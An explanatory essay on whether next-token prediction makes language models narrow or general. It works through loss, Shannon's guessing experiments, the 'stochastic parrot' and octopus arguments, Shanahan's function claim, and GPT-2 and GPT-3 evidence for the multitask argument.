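# Is next-token prediction a narrow task or a general one?

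## What is a language model trained to do?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are first trained on a single task, which is to estimate what comes next given the text so far. Researchers call this next-token prediction. The resulting programs have a wide range of uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, describes leading AI systems passing licensing exams in law and medicine and writing working software from simple prompts. Whether such a program counts as narrow or general depends partly on what the training task involves, which is mostly uncontroversial.

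### Tokens and probabilities

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word is split into several. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues that introduced GPT-2, describes this way of splitting text as a middle ground between using whole words and using single characters. The smallest units are single bytes, so the model can assign a probability to any string, including misspellings, computer code and languages other than English.

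When the model receives a stretch of text, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. The numbers are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over possible next tokens. After "The capital of France is", a model might put 0.8 on "Paris" and 0.05 on "a" (as in "a large city"), and spread the remaining 0.15 over the other 50,255 tokens.

A model of this kind only ever gives probabilities for one token at a time, but these are enough to fix the probability of a whole text. The chain rule of probability makes the connection. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ,

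P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose that after "The capital of France is" the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, then gives a comma 0.25 once "Paris" is in place, then gives "which" 0.1 after the comma. The probability of the continuation "Paris, which" is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.02.

The chain rule is an identity, so it holds for any distribution over sequences. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that, as a result, some next-token predictor exactly matches every way of producing sequences, including the way people write or solve problems. Predicting one token at a time therefore does not, in principle, limit what a model can express. We can't infer from the chain rule whether training will find the matching predictor.

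### The loss

Training needs a measure of how good a prediction was. The standard one is the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log₂ P(actual next token | tokens so far)

The loss is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Software usually uses natural logarithms, which only changes the unit. If the text continues with "Paris" and the model had given "Paris" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.32 bits. If the model had given it 0.01, the loss would be 6.64 bits. The loss is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A model with GPT-2's vocabulary that treated every token as equally likely would have a loss of about 15.6 bits on each prediction.

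Because logarithms turn products into sums, the losses on single tokens add up to the loss on the whole text. In the example above, the losses on the three tokens are 0.32, 2 and 3.32 bits. They total 5.64 bits, which is minus the logarithm of 0.02, the probability of the whole text. For a given text, lowering the average loss per token is therefore the same as raising the probability the model gives to the whole text.

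Training adjusts a model to improve a quantity called the training objective, which for next-token prediction is the average loss over the training text. The adjustable values in a model are called weights, and the largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion of them. The training program takes a batch of text and runs the model at every position in it. It then averages the losses and works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower that average. It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch. For the largest current models, training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

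The logarithm rewards accurate probabilities and penalises overconfidence. Suppose that in the training text "The capital of France is" continues with "Paris" 80% of the time and with "a" the other 20%. A model that puts 0.8 on "Paris" and 0.2 on "a" loses 0.72 bits on average. A model that puts 0.99 on "Paris" and 0.01 on "a" loses almost nothing when "Paris" comes next but 6.64 bits when "a" does, for an average of 1.34 bits. The average loss is lowest, here 0.72 bits, when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Even then it stays above zero, because ordinary text is not fully predictable.

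### Shannon's experiments on printed English

That unavoidable remainder is called entropy, and both the term and the task go back to Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treated a written language as a source that emits one symbol after another, each with a probability that depends on the symbols before it. Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem of sending messages efficiently. To show how closely statistics alone could imitate English, he generated text by hand. He opened a book at random and wrote down a letter, turned to another page, read on until he met the same letter, and wrote down the letter that followed it. This produced vaguely English gibberish. When he used words instead of letters, the result included "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer", where each word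 plausibly follows the one before it but the phrase as a whole is about nothing.

Three years later, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon had people predict text one letter at a time. The subject guessed the first letter of an unfamiliar passage, was told the right letter if the guess was wrong, and then guessed the next letter with the correct text so far in view. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the subject guessed 89 correctly, or 69%. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations are possible. In a second version, the subject kept guessing each letter until they got it right. Of 102 symbols, 79 took one guess and only eight took more than five.

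Context made a large difference. Someone who knows nothing of the preceding text does best to guess a space, which is right about 18% of the time. With 100 preceding letters in view, Shannon's subject named the next one at the first attempt in 80 cases out of 100. From such counts he estimated the entropy of English at that range as between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, against 4.76 bits if all 27 symbols were equally likely. He put the performance down to the enormous knowledge of a language's statistics that every speaker has without being aware of it, and he listed words, idioms, clichés and grammar as its contents. (The sample of subjects was tiny, and Shannon himself noted considerable sampling error in the figures.)

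*Express Your Doubts* (2025) notes that a player of the guessing game has to name the actual next letter, whereas a language model has to estimate a probability. The player can do perfectly well by putting the candidates in the right order, but the model's loss also depends on how much more likely it rates the first candidate than the second. This is why the overconfident model in the example above was penalized.

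### Objective, procedure and algorithm

The phrase "next-token prediction" refers to at least four things that need separate names, and arguments about language models often shift from one to another. Bachmann and Nagarajan, for example, complain that writers use it interchangeably for a way of training and a way of producing text.

The training objective is the average loss, which scores the probabilities a model produces, regardless of how the model computes them.

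In training, a language model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, even where it would have written something different. This is called teacher forcing. If the model puts most of its probability on "Lyon" after "The capital of France is", its loss is high, but the next prediction still starts from "The capital of France is Paris". In Shannon's first guessing experiment, the experimenter likewise corrected every wrong letter before the subject went on.

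After training, a language model produces text by autoregressive generation, with no true text to consult. The program picks a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. Shannon did a version of this by hand with a book. The training objective doesn't determine how the program picks each token. The program may always take the most probable one, or it may draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

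In generation, unlike in teacher forcing, a wrong token stays in the text and every later prediction builds on it. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the usual calculation for a question with exactly one correct answer. If the model errs on each token with probability 0.01, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, which is more than 0.86. Critics have used this to argue against next-token prediction itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that it applies only to generation and even assumes a model that predicts very well when the preceding text is correct. A program that checked the output and went back after an error might still recover the right answer from such a model. The calculation therefore does not settle how good a predictor training produces.

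The fourth thing is the algorithm that training leaves in the weights, meaning the steps by which the finished model gets from the text so far to its probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the training process discovers the patterns that make up a model's internal features, whereas older software relied on rules that programmers wrote by hand. The objective constrains the algorithm only through the probabilities it produces. For example, two models might give "42" the same high probability after "17 + 25 =", one because that exact line was common in its training text and the other because its weights carry out addition. Both have the same loss on this line, but they give different results on sums that the training text did not contain. A researcher can't tell which kind of model they have from the objective alone, and has to try such sums or examine the computation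 inside the model.

This first phase of training is called pretraining, and a model that has had no other training is called a base model. Given a question, a base model continues the text in whatever way its training data make likely, which may be with an answer or with a list of further questions. Post-training is later training on example answers, human preferences or checked results, and it changes the objective. Public chat services run on models that have gone through post-training.

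Through in-context learning, a model can perform a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, the text that a user supplies. This happens after training and does not change the model's weights. If a prompt lists three English words with their French equivalents and ends with a fourth English word, a capable base model will tend to continue with the French for the fourth, because the prompt has made a translation the most probable continuation.

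### Narrow and general

The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines narrow AI as a type of system "focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem", and general AI as a type that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". It notes that many people reserve the term "general AI" for a system that can perform every task a human can. The weaker sense is the relevant one here, so a system can be general and still fall well short of human ability in many areas.

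Even under the weaker sense, people can disagree about which tasks to count. The ISO/IEC wording counts the tasks that a system performs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts tasks that people can adapt a system to do, so it lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI. Developers can adapt such predictors to related tasks, such as finding where small molecules bind to a protein. Under the ISO/IEC wording, AlphaFold 3 looks closer to narrow because all of those tasks concern molecules. Below, "generality" means the range of distinct tasks that a system can do or learn to do, with the choice between "do" and "learn" stated where it matters.

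The word "task" is also ambiguous. ISO/IEC define a task as an action required to achieve a specific goal, and their examples include both creating predictions and creating translations. By that definition, a model that continues an English sentence and the words "in French:" with a correct French sentence performs a prediction task and a translation task with the same output. Someone who counts only the prediction task will find one task, repeated for every text the model sees, while someone who counts tasks like translation will find a new one with almost every prompt.

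Radford and colleagues, who built GPT-2, wrote that the machine-learning systems of the time were better described as "narrow experts" than as "competent generalists". They suspected that the cause was the habit of training each system on a single task with examples from a single domain. They proposed instead to train a model only on next-token prediction, over a large and varied collection of web pages, and expected it to learn many tasks as a result.

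Some people argue that a language model is narrow, however varied its output, because its training consists of predicting the next token. Others argue that next-token prediction is a general task, because human text comes from so many different tasks that predicting it well requires performing many of them.

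## What do "just autocomplete" and "stochastic parrot" claim?

When people call a language model "just autocomplete" or a "stochastic parrot", they may be making any of four claims:

- The meaning claim: a system that learns only from word forms cannot learn what the words refer to.
- The mechanism claim: a language model stitches text together from statistics about which words occur with which.
- The function claim: whatever a user sees, the model's operation is next-token prediction.
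- The breadth claim: a single training objective produces a system with a single task, so a language model is narrow by construction.

Only the breadth claim is about how many tasks a system can do. The other claims are logically separate from it and from one another. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that a mechanism for predicting words might in principle also be sensitive to meaning. They add that real parrots mimic sounds and don't predict words.

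### The meaning claim

In 2020, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller gave the meaning claim its best-known form in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute back to a blog post, a response and a long Twitter argument in 2018.

Bender and Koller define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. Language models learn by predicting strings, so "their only input is form", as Bender put it in the 2026 lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*.

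The argument rests on a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are on separate uninhabited islands. Each finds a telegraph left by earlier visitors, and they exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can never see either island, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns. It notices that certain words appear in similar places and learns to treat them as roughly interchangeable. After listening long enough, it can predict quite accurately how B will answer A. But O has never seen a coconut, and it could not pick one out of a heap of objects.

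O becomes lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Much of the conversation is small talk, which O can handle with replies like those it has overheard. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B got on with it. O has no idea what the instructions describe. General praise may satisfy A, but only because A reads a meaning into it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller think O must fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting the words with actual sticks and bears, as well as reasoning and ingenuity. They tried a similar message on GPT-2, which produced fluent but unhelpful text.

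The story supports two conclusions. The first, that O can't identify a coconut, follows almost directly from the set-up. The second, that O will eventually send A the wrong text, is a prediction about what a learner can do with words alone. It needs the extra assumption that nobody can write good advice about bears and sticks without a link to the real objects. That assumption might be false for a system that had learned from a library of survival guides instead of two people's conversation.

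Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that there is a great deal of text to learn from. They replied that people constantly say new things about new situations, so O would need an endless stock of ready answers. They also allowed that a large stock might be enough to score well on tests where nobody expects perfection. The original claim about meaning is therefore compatible with good performance on many tasks.

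One reply rejects the definition of meaning. Grzankowski and colleagues expect much of the debate to depend on whether one accepts distributional semantics, the view that a word's meaning lies in its patterns of use among other words. Someone who accepts it will think O has learned a good deal of meaning, while someone who requires a link to objects or intentions will think it hasn't, even if the two agree about every message O sends.

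Another reply concerns the argument's scope. Bender and Koller also argued that a learner that saw a vast amount of Java code, but never saw what any of the programs do, could not learn to run them. According to *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, current models do seem to have access to the meaning of Java, and one could even take this as support for the view that meaning requires grounding, a connection to things outside the text. Programs have effects that can be checked, so training that runs the code and rewards correct results would supply such a connection. The critics' argument then leaves out today's leading models if it covers only systems that learn by predicting strings, and goes beyond its own premises if it also covers models that learn from images or checked results.

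The dilemma is a good reply to people who apply the octopus argument to every chatbot. It is a weaker objection to Bender and Koller's own argument, because they said that a learner could acquire meaning from text combined with other suitable data. Their argument is about learning from form alone, so it applies most directly to base models.

### The mechanism claim

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (credited as "Shmargaret Shmitchell"). The paper is mainly about the risks of building ever larger language models, including environmental harm, financial cost, poorly documented training data, and how easily fluent text can mislead people.

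The passage that made *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* famous defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine and "without any reference to meaning". *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes the passage in full. The definition contains both a version of the meaning claim and the mechanism claim, which is about how the system works.

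A simple version of the mechanism is Shannon's procedure of finding a word in a book and writing down the word that follows it. Nobody could build a modern model by extending that procedure, because there are too many possible contexts. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens, and almost none of them occur in any training text. A model therefore has to treat a context it has never seen as similar to ones it has. The strongest form of the mechanism claim is that models blend the continuations of superficially similar contexts, and that their fluency requires nothing more.

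People often object to "stochastic parrot" on the weak ground that parrots repeat what they have heard, whereas language models write new sentences. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and a random process can easily combine old pieces in a new way. Shannon's phrase about a frontal attack on an English writer was probably new, and he produced it using only pairs of neighbouring words. A better test would use problems whose right answer differs from what familiar word combinations suggest.

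The main reply is that the claim is about the algorithm in the weights, which the training objective does not determine. A model might stitch text together in some cases and perform a more structured computation in others. Grzankowski and colleagues note that models draw on many earlier tokens and the relations between them. As a sign of higher-level structure, they cite abstract features that Anthropic researchers identified inside a model in 2024. Whether such findings refute the mechanism claim depends on what models compute internally, and the fact that their output is probabilistic doesn't settle that.

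The 2021 paper also makes more specific denials, in a passage that Salvaggio (2026) goes through sentence by sentence in *🎯🦜*. The passage begins by denying that a model's text is grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind, on the grounds that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the paper, observes that much of the data consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners, but answers that the data preserve the outward form of these exchanges and not the intentions behind them.

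He finds it hardest to accept the claim that a language model has no model of the reader, because companies adjust their models, partly through human feedback, to suit an imagined reader. That adjustment might give a model useful information about readers even if it has no intentions of its own. The claim that it has no model of the world is separate, since a system could represent the positions of pieces on a chessboard without any intention to communicate them.

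### Bender's clarifications and the question of capability

Bender returned to the phrase in 2026, in a May essay on Medium, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, and in a June interview with *IEEE Spectrum*. She calls "stochastic parrot" a description of language models, not a hypothesis about them, and points out that the word "stochastic" already allows for novel output. She grants that multimodal models, which process images or sound as well as text, may meet a thin definition of understanding, such as connecting words with something other than words. She also declines to rank models on a scale of progress, so the phrase does not place them at the bottom of one.

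She limits its target as well. According to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, a summary of the interview, she never meant the phrase as a label for all AI, only for large language models that generate text, and she did not mean it as an insult. (Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had applied it more widely still. Tyson, in *LLM?*, recalls his tweet "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u".)

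If the phrase is only a description, no test result is supposed to refute it, but then it also gives us no reason to expect a bad result. Someone who says a model will fail at legal research because it is a stochastic parrot is making a prediction, and should give it up if the model does legal research well.

Descriptions can still support conclusions about capability when combined with another premise. For example, knowing that a bridge is wooden helps us work out how many lorries it can carry only if we also know something about the strength of wood. The parrot description needs a similar premise, such as that a system without access to meaning cannot give useful advice about an unfamiliar situation. Bender and Koller's bear example provides a premise of this kind. People can test it by asking models about unfamiliar situations, and a run of good answers would count against the premise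 even if the description were still accurate.

Mitchell (2026), in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, defends a more modest use of the phrase, saying it was designed to name the error of inferring intelligence from fluent language because people associate the two. The point is sound, since a system can be fluent and wrong, but it only blocks an inference from fluency. Someone who thinks a model is capable because the programs it writes run, or because it answers exam questions correctly, has not made that inference. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a reply to Mitchell's defence, argues that the further claim that models lack the internal operations that make up reasoning must be judged separately.

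Bender's statements differ in what they imply about capability. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Inie write that even flawless execution of a task that people associate with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. On this view, the criticism would hold however many tasks a model did perfectly. But in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, which The Student Life covered in *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

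Taken literally, the lecture remark is a false claim about capability. On an exam of 100 four-option questions with a pass mark of 60, someone guessing at random would get about 25 right and have less than a one in a hundred billion chance of passing. Models that pass professional exams are therefore not guessing at random. A more charitable reading is that nothing in the procedure is aimed at truth, so true answers are a by-product of producing likely text. That may be right, but a by-product can be very reliable. This reading gives users a reason to check answers, since a wrong one may sound just as fluent as a right one, but we can't infer from it how often they will find an error.

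### The function claim

Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, set out the function claim in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He argues that whether a user asks a chatbot for a joke, a fact or a computer program, the language model inside it only ever receives one kind of question, which is how a given fragment of text might continue. He says this is still true after fine-tuning with human feedback.

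His argument depends on separating the model from the product. The "bare-bones" model, as he calls it, is only the mathematical function from a text to its next-token probabilities. It does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot, which adds a loop for autoregressive generation and another that alternates between the user's messages and the replies. People call both the function and the chatbot a "large language model", so they easily apply a statement about one to the other. The claim is strongest for the bare-bones model, because it is true of that model by definition.

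As Grzankowski and colleagues quote him, Shanahan still found it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve unseen reasoning problems. He also wrote that a great many tasks that demand intelligence in people "can be reduced to next-token prediction". In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) regretted this wording and said that "cast as" would have been better. The correction matters because a predictor still has to find the sum when we cast an addition problem as next-token prediction.

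In the same note, Shanahan rejects the view that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. He is concerned with when it is appropriate to use the word "belief". He thinks the word originally belongs to situations like walking over to a pot, seeing whether it is full of water and reporting back, which a simple text chatbot cannot do. As developers add cameras, web access, the ability to run code or a robot body, he sees less and less need for caution about using the word. These additions change what the whole system can do, while the language model inside it still predicts tokens.

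Grzankowski and colleagues accept that language models predict tokens but reject the "just". They argue that a critic could equally call a model just a number cruncher, since its operations are linear algebra. People who resist this description usually reply that the model is trained to predict the next token correctly. But that reply accepts that a higher-level description can be true of the same machine, so they need a reason to rule out still higher ones. Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that later training can change a model's function.

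They also argue that next-token prediction doesn't explain why models differ in what they can do. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both work by next-token prediction, so to explain why the baseball model can name the pitchers of the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg, we have to say what each model has learned. They compare "just next-token prediction" to the gene's-eye view in biology, which treats genes as the only units on which natural selection acts. They think both views mistake an account of how something gets assembled for an account of its whole structure.

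This seems right as an argument against "just". It doesn't refute the function claim itself, because a true description can still be a poor explanation of most of what interests us. But the paper concedes too much when it says that if everyone were convinced that AI systems were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see how such systems could be a threat, or anything more than a clever gimmick. That doesn't follow, because if a predictor's tokens form a working computer virus, the virus does the same damage whether or not we call the system just a next-token predictor.

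### The breadth claim

The breadth claim goes beyond all of this, because it draws a conclusion about the range of tasks that a system can do. As an argument, it looks like this:

1. Developers train a language model on one objective, next-token prediction.
2. A system with one training objective learns one task.
3. A system that does only one task is narrow.
4. Therefore, a language model is narrow.

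The first premise is true of a base model. The problem is the word "task", which must mean the same thing in the second and third premises for the argument to work.

Suppose that a task is whatever the training objective scores. Then the second premise is true by definition, but the third is not, because a single objective can cover any number of activities. Take k different tasks, such as translating, adding and summarising, and let L₁ to Lₖ be a system's losses on them. Define a new loss as their average:

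L = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ) / k

Suppose we train a system to lower L, its average loss on k tasks. The system has one objective, but if L is very small, it must be good at all k tasks, because none of the losses can fall below zero and so no single loss can exceed k times L. We therefore can't infer how many activities a system performs from how many objectives it has.

Suppose instead that a task means something like translation or addition, as in the ISO/IEC examples. The third premise becomes plausible, since a system that could only translate would be narrow. But the second premise is no longer true by definition and needs evidence, because it is now a claim about what training on one objective produces. Radford and colleagues built GPT-2 expecting the opposite. The argument seems compelling only when someone uses the definition to support the second premise and tasks like translation to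 support the third.

"Just autocomplete" suggests, without stating it, that a language model can do only one thing because it has one objective. The prominent critics discussed here do not make this argument in their 2026 work. Bender comes closest. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, she refers to systems that are "supposedly general" and contrasts text generators with protein-folding models, which are built on carefully constructed datasets. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she objects that the label "AI" suggests a single technology that can fold proteins, play chess and translate. This is a separate objection, to grouping unrelated systems under one name.

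Her lecture offers a better way to question a claim of generality, which is to ask how the developer has defined the task and whether the input contains enough information for an accurate output. The answers will differ from task to task. A text model may have enough information to correct a spelling mistake but not to determine whether Shanahan's pot is full. Someone who asks these questions might well find that a system is less general than its seller claims, but they would learn this from the tasks, not from the objective.

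### Why the other claims do not entail it

The meaning claim does not entail the breadth claim because some systems have one property without the other. A system that does not connect words to what they refer to might still sort names, check the form of a syllogism, fix punctuation and convert dates, since text contains everything these tasks require. Conversely, a camera that recognises a single species of bird connects its output to real birds but does only one task. The meaning claim, if true, may rule out some tasks, but it does not reduce the remaining ones to a single task.

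The mechanism claim is more closely linked to narrowness. If a model only recombines familiar patterns, it should do worse on problems unlike anything in its training text, and this would limit its ability to learn new tasks. But the patterns could still come from law, cooking, programming and thousands of other fields. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), Bender says both that language models only manipulate form and that they imitate how people use language in many different contexts. Such a system would be shallow, but fairly broad if we count the tasks it does rather than those it could learn.

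The function claim describes the format of a model's output. The chain rule implies that every way of producing text has a matching next-token predictor, so this format excludes no task whose result can be written down. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a language model as a machine that predicts the next token, and does so in a chapter about using such models to solve specific tasks. Similarly, a computer processor carries out simple instructions from a fixed list, yet computers have many uses.

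A more careful critic could drop the premise about one objective and one task, and argue from what the objective rewards. Next-token prediction rewards the model for giving a high probability to whatever came next in the training text, not for translating correctly, so any skill at translation is incidental and may be unreliable. This argument doesn't rely on an ambiguous word, but it is weak where the training text contains a good translation. There, the likely continuation and the correct one are the same, so a model that can't translate will tend to have a higher loss. How much skill this produces depends on whether a model can predict such text well in some easier way.

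## Why would predicting human text require learning many tasks?

Being able to translate lowers a model's loss on text that contains good translations. The same is true of arithmetic, summarization and question answering in text that contains good examples of them. Radford and colleagues expected that a good enough predictor would have to learn all of these tasks. If so, next-token prediction is a meta-task, a single task that a system can do well only by doing many others.

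### The multitask argument

The argument starts from a standard way of describing a task in machine learning. Learning to translate English into French means learning a conditional distribution, p(output | input), where the input is an English sentence and the output is a French one. A general system has to do different things with the same input, such as translating a sentence on one occasion and summarising it on another. It therefore has to model

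p(output | input, task)

Researchers had often specified which task to perform through the design of the system, for example by giving each task its own component. Radford and colleagues adopted McCann and colleagues' (2018) simpler idea of writing the task in words. A translation example becomes one sequence, with the instruction "translate to french" followed by the English text and the French text. A reading-comprehension example has the instruction "answer the question" followed by a document, a question and an answer. A language model can process either sequence like any other text.

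The losses on the parts of such a sequence add up to the loss on the whole:

total loss = loss(task) + loss(input | task) + loss(output | task, input)

Training a dedicated translation system minimizes only the last term, while training a language model minimizes the sum of all three. Radford and colleagues point out that a model with the lowest possible total loss also has the lowest possible loss on the output. The average loss on any prediction is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies, as in the "Paris" example. Because the three terms score different predictions, a sufficiently flexible model can match the frequencies in all of them at once, so the total reaches its minimum only when every term does. A perfect predictor of these sequences is therefore as good at translation as a dedicated system could be, by the dedicated system's own training measure.

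This reasoning assumes the model has enough capacity. A model with too few weights to match every distribution has to make trade-offs. If only one token in 10,000 belongs to a translation, such a model may reach a lower total loss by translating badly and predicting everything else slightly better.

The argument also assumes that training finds the minimum. Radford and colleagues thought reaching the minimum was the real problem. In their preliminary experiments, large language models learned several tasks from sequences of this kind, but much more slowly than models that received explicit supervision.

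Finally, predicting text requires learning a task only if the training text contains demonstrations of it. If no document translates Basque into Welsh, two models could both reach the minimum loss and still give completely different Welsh translations of the same Basque sentence. A model's ability to do this translation would come from how it generalises, which reaching the minimum loss doesn't determine.

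Even when all three assumptions hold, the ideal predictor reproduces what people write, including their mistakes. Suppose 70% of the people who answer a question in writing get it right and 30% repeat a common misconception. The ideal predictor gives the misconception a probability of 0.3. A program that samples its answers from these probabilities will be wrong as often as the writers. One that always picks the most probable answer will be right every time, but it would be wrong every time if most writers held the misconception. The probabilities also depend on the preceding text, so an arithmetic mistake is more likely after a page of careless arithmetic.

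Most web pages aren't divided into task, input and output. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that it was a large step from sequences with that structure to ordinary language. They speculated that a model with enough capacity would begin to infer which task a text demonstrates, and perform it, because doing so improves its predictions.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" lists passages from GPT-2's training data that contain both French and English versions of a phrase. One writer uses the phrase "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and adds "[I'm not a fool]" in brackets. Another quotes "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" and then gives the English, "Patented without government warranty". A model that has learned only which English words are common might give "Patented" a probability of 1 in 10,000 at that point, for a loss of 13.3 bits. A model that has learned to connect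 "Brevet" with patents might give it 1 in 4, for a loss of 2 bits. Training therefore favours the second model, even though nobody labelled these passages as translation exercises.

### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do

Because the argument depends on demonstrations, Radford and colleagues wanted plentiful and varied text. They collected pages from links on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users. After cleaning, this left slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They trained four models on it, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, and tested them on tasks without any further training.

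The best result was in reading comprehension. On CoQA, a set of conversations about short documents, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer. This matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had learned from more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-2 had not used. People score about 89. Some of the test documents were in GPT-2's training data, but the researchers estimated that this added no more than about one point, and the questions were too recent to be there. They also found that GPT-2 often used simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the document.

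GPT-2 was much weaker at translation. From English to French, it scored 5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, which was slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. From French to English, it scored 11.5, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without translated examples. But the researchers were surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data and found only about 10 megabytes of French in it.

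OpenAI researchers prompted GPT-2 to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" after each one. Internet users put this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before summaries. GPT-2's summaries scored 21.4 on an average of standard overlap measures, barely above the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. Without "TL;DR:", its score fell to 15.0. The summaries were poor, but the drop is good evidence that a few characters of ordinary text could prompt the model to perform a particular task.

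GPT-2 answered 4.1% of factual questions exactly right. The smallest of the four models scored no better than 1%, which is the result of always giving the most common answer to each type of question. Radford and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 was far from usable in practice. The tests support the claim that a predictor begins to learn many tasks, but not that it learns them well.

OpenAI next tested whether more capacity would help. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. To test its in-context learning, the researchers gave it every task purely as text, with a few worked examples in the prompt for the "few-shot" tests. Larger models were much better at in-context learning across tasks, and GPT-3 sometimes came close to the best earlier systems that had received extra training for a specific task.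 It still struggled on some datasets, and its scores on others were hard to interpret because it had been trained on so much of the web.

OpenAI kept the same training objective from GPT-2 to GPT-3 but made the model larger, and many abilities improved together, roughly as the multitask argument predicts. However, the training data also changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from size and how much from data.

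### Predicting what produced the text

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an author of both papers, has gone further, arguing that predicting text well requires learning about whatever led people to write it, as well as the tasks it demonstrates.

Sutskever's best-known example is a detective novel, which he described to Spencer Greenberg in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). On the last page, the detective is about to name the criminal, and the next word is the name. A reader who has paid close attention can often narrow the suspects to two or three. If a neural network can do this too, Sutskever argued, it must have understood something significant about the novel. He added that understanding is a nebulous concept, but how well a model predicts the next word is easy to measure.

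The example works well because every suspect's name fits the sentence, so grammar and common phrases don't help much. But a predictor might still find the name because it has read a review that gives away the ending, or because it has learned that the murderer in this kind of novel is rarely the obvious suspect. To use the example as a test of understanding, we would need a new novel, preferably one that breaks with the conventions.

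The name also contributes very little to the loss. With ten equally likely suspects, the loss on the name is 3.3 bits, and a model that narrows them down to two reduces it to 1 bit. In a novel of 100,000 tokens with a typical loss of 3 bits per token, that 2.3-bit reduction is less than a thousandth of 1% of the total. A model could therefore have an excellent average loss on detective novels without working out who did it. In fairness to Sutskever, following a plot also helps a model predict many other words in a novel, such as those that depend on who speaks next and what they already know, and these reductions add up.

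In the same interview, Greenberg remarked that people have repeatedly been wrong when they said a computer could do a certain task only if it could do everything a person can. Sutskever agreed and gave chess as an example of a task that turned out to be quite narrow. The detective example relies on the same kind of intuition about what a task requires. That intuition is more plausible for text than for chess, because text covers so many subjects, but it could still be wrong.

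In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether next-token prediction could surpass human performance. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token very well requires understanding the reality that gave rise to the text. What people write depends on their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good predictor would learn about those. He suggested that one could then ask a model what a person with much greater insight and ability than anyone alive would do, and it might well extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data.

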